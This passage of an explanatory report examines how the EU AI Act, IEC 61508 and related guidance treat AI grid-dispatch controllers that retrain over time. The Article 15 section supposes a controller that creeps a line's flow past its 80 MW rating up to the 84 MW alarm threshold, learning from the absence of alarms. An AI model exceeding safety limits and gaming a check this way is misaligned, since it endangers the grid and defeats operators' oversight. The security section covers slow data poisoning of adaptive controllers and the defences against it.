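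The amended law gives Eurelectric much of what it wanted for optimisation tools but keeps the test based on what happens when a system fails. That test is sensible for dispatch, because the danger depends more on what stands between the model and the generators than on the model's stated purpose. The weakness is that duties drop sharply for an AI dispatch tool that is not a safety component. Its provider would not have to register it or document its tests under the Act, and would mainly have to support its staff's understanding of AI.

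### The duties for a high-risk controller

The amending regulation left the main technical duties for high-risk systems unchanged. Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life, including tests against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but the Act does not specify the thresholds. For dispatch, a provider would do better to use the largest violation and the longest run of violations as metrics than an average cost gap.

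Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must normally keep any logs they control for at least six months. Six months might be too short to trace data errors like ERCOT's, some of which could go unnoticed for longer.

Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too readily, and override or stop it. A stop button meets only part of this duty. On a five-minute cycle, operators would also need a display that shows why a dispatch is unusual and a fallback that can take over immediately.

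Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness. For systems that keep learning, providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

Such a loop could arise on the two-generator grid. Suppose the controller retrains every week on its own record and treats any flow that set off no alarm as acceptable. The line's limit is 80 MW, but the alarm sounds only above 84 MW. Each extra megawatt from the cheaper unit saves €30 an hour, so the controller gradually raises the flow to 84 MW, and every week without an alarm adds data that makes the overload look acceptable. Engineers can break the loop by always taking the limit from the equipment's rating. They should also test each update on cases that the controller's earlier decisions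 did not influence.

Before a high-risk system goes into service, its provider must check it against these requirements in a conformity assessment. The European Parliament and Council note that, among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones can currently require assessment by an outside body. The provider of a dispatch controller would assess its own product, so "approval" under the Act would usually mean a declaration signed by the provider, which market surveillance authorities can check later.

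### When an update needs a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the technical requirements or alters the intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning and to its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the original assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

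Routine retraining on another year of similar data would probably not be a substantial modification if the new version passes the same tests. Changing the reward to allow larger overloads would probably count as one, because it affects robustness. Many cases are less clear, such as a retrained model whose dispatch is cheaper on average but worse in heat waves. Eurelectric asked the Commission to clarify the term "substantial modification", and CERRE reported in June 2026 that guidelines on it were in preparation.

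It is also unclear whether the exception in Article 43, which applies to systems that "continue to learn", covers a frozen policy that an engineer retrains every month. This may not matter much, because the general definition already excludes changes that the provider planned in the original assessment.

Article 111 separately exempts systems that entered service before 2 December 2027 from the high-risk duties, unless their design changes significantly after that date. An operator could therefore install a closed-loop controller in November 2027 and avoid the duties for as long as its design stays largely the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

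Recital 177 of the Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification. A controller that has never had a conformity assessment has no list of changes planned in advance, so retraining it might end the exemption. The safest legal choice would be not to retrain it, even as new lines, loads and limits make it less suitable for the grid.

### Functional safety standards

Engineers have long used IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, to judge equipment that prevents accidents. The standard is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it, and following it does not in itself establish compliance with the AI Act.

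The standard starts with a hazard analysis, which leads to a list of safety functions, such as disconnecting a line before it overheats. Each function receives a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, according to how much risk it must remove. For a function that operates continuously, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and level 4 requires fewer than one per 100 million hours.

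Software does not wear out, so the standard mainly regulates how it is developed. Engineers must specify what the software should do, trace each requirement through the design and code, and verify the result. They must analyse the impact of any modification before making it, and repeat the affected checks afterwards. For functions at levels 2 to 4, the 2010 edition advises against AI-based fault correction and software that reconfigures itself while running.

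A neural network fits this process badly because no line of code corresponds to a requirement such as "never exceed 80 MW". Testing alone is a poor substitute. By the earlier calculation for a retrained policy, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years. The test period would restart after each retraining unless engineers could show that the earlier evidence still applied.

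ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, discusses how to use AI in safety-related systems but sets no requirements. It sorts uses of AI by their connection to safety, from AI that makes decisions inside a safety function to AI that cannot affect safety because engineers have isolated it. It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class, the second needs additional methods and evidence, and no known methods are sufficient for the third.

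A learned detector that hands over control automatically would belong to the most demanding type of use. A dispatch policy behind an independent, conventional safeguard would belong to a less demanding type, because the safety claim depends on the safeguard. A small verified network might fit the second technology class, while a large one that keeps changing could fall into the third. The successor project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to set requirements, with separate parts for guidance and examples.

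Dispatch is not usually a safety function in this sense, because protective relays disconnect overloaded equipment whatever the dispatch software does. However, relays do not protect the electricity supply, and many of them operating correctly in succession can still cause a blackout.

### Security guidance for operational technology

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies, including Australia's, published guidance on integrating AI into operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance creates no legal duties. Its four principles are to understand AI and its risks, consider whether the use is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe ways to fail.

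The advice suits learned dispatch well. An operator should be able to test a model away from live equipment, watch for declining performance and keep the grid running without it. The operator should also consider whether AI is needed at all, since conventional solvers handle many single-snapshot AC-OPF problems within seconds.

False measurements can mislead a frozen policy only while they are arriving, but an adaptive controller may learn from them and keep making bad decisions after the data are correct again. An attacker could also introduce the errors slowly enough that each update looks normal. Article 15 of the AI Act requires measures against manipulated training data where appropriate. A practical defence is to quarantine new data, compare them with independent measurements and keep an older version of the model ready.

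US federal guidance on AI is also largely voluntary for grid operators. The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the standards agency, recommends that organisations govern, map, measure and manage risks throughout a system's life. The Department of Homeland Security's 2024 framework for critical infrastructure divides responsibilities among developers, operators and others. Neither framework sets a threshold that a dispatch controller must meet or replaces the mandatory NERC standards.

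| Text | Status | Position on later changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | EU law, from 2 December 2027 | Allows learning, with control of feedback loops and a new assessment after substantial modifications |
| Commission guidelines | Interpretation, not binding | Guidance on substantial modification in preparation in mid-2026 |
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary standard | Impact analysis and renewed checks for each modification |
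| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report without requirements | Additional evidence and supervision for machine learning |
| Joint guidance of December 2025 | Advice | Testing, monitoring and a safe way to fail |
| NIST framework | Advice | Risk management throughout the system's life |

### Three ways to handle adaptation

The most cautious approach is to freeze the controller and approve each new version separately. Every text in the table permits this, and it fits IEC 61508 best. It also makes past decisions easier to reconstruct, but an outdated policy stays in service while each new version goes through validation.

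A second approach is to approve a range of updates in advance. The AI Act explicitly allows this if the original assessment covers them. A plan for a dispatch controller could fix its inputs, the sources of its training data, the acceptance tests and the conditions for returning to an older version. In North America, the plan would also have to fit the change-control rules described in the previous section.

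Such a plan should limit the controller's outputs as well as its parameters, because a tiny parameter change can push a dispatch over a limit. Small changes can also add up over several updates. If each update may change unit A's output by at most 2 MW in a set of reference states, five updates in the same direction could raise it from 70 to 80 MW on a hot day, when the line can carry only 70 MW. Each version therefore has to pass a comparison with both its predecessor and the version originally assessed. The reference states cannot cover everything, so the dispatches still need an independent check. For small networks, a formal verifier could also run automatically before each update.

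The third approach lets the controller learn continuously inside fixed safeguards. The AI Act does not prohibit this, and Article 15 plainly expects some systems to learn continuously. But a plan that let the controller learn anything from its data would hardly describe changes determined in advance. The provider could argue instead that the safeguards keep the system compliant whatever the policy learns. That argument is untested, and it depends on safeguards that cover ramping and N-1 security as well as present line flows. Only the logic of these safeguards could be fixed, because their line limits must stay up to date.

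Under IEC 61508, continuous learning is realistic only for a policy outside the safety function. A learned safeguard should stay frozen between full approvals, because there may be nothing else to catch its mistakes. For the dispatch policy, updates within an approved range seem the best compromise. Continuous learning would adapt faster, but probably not much faster to gradual changes, which can take weeks to show up in the data.
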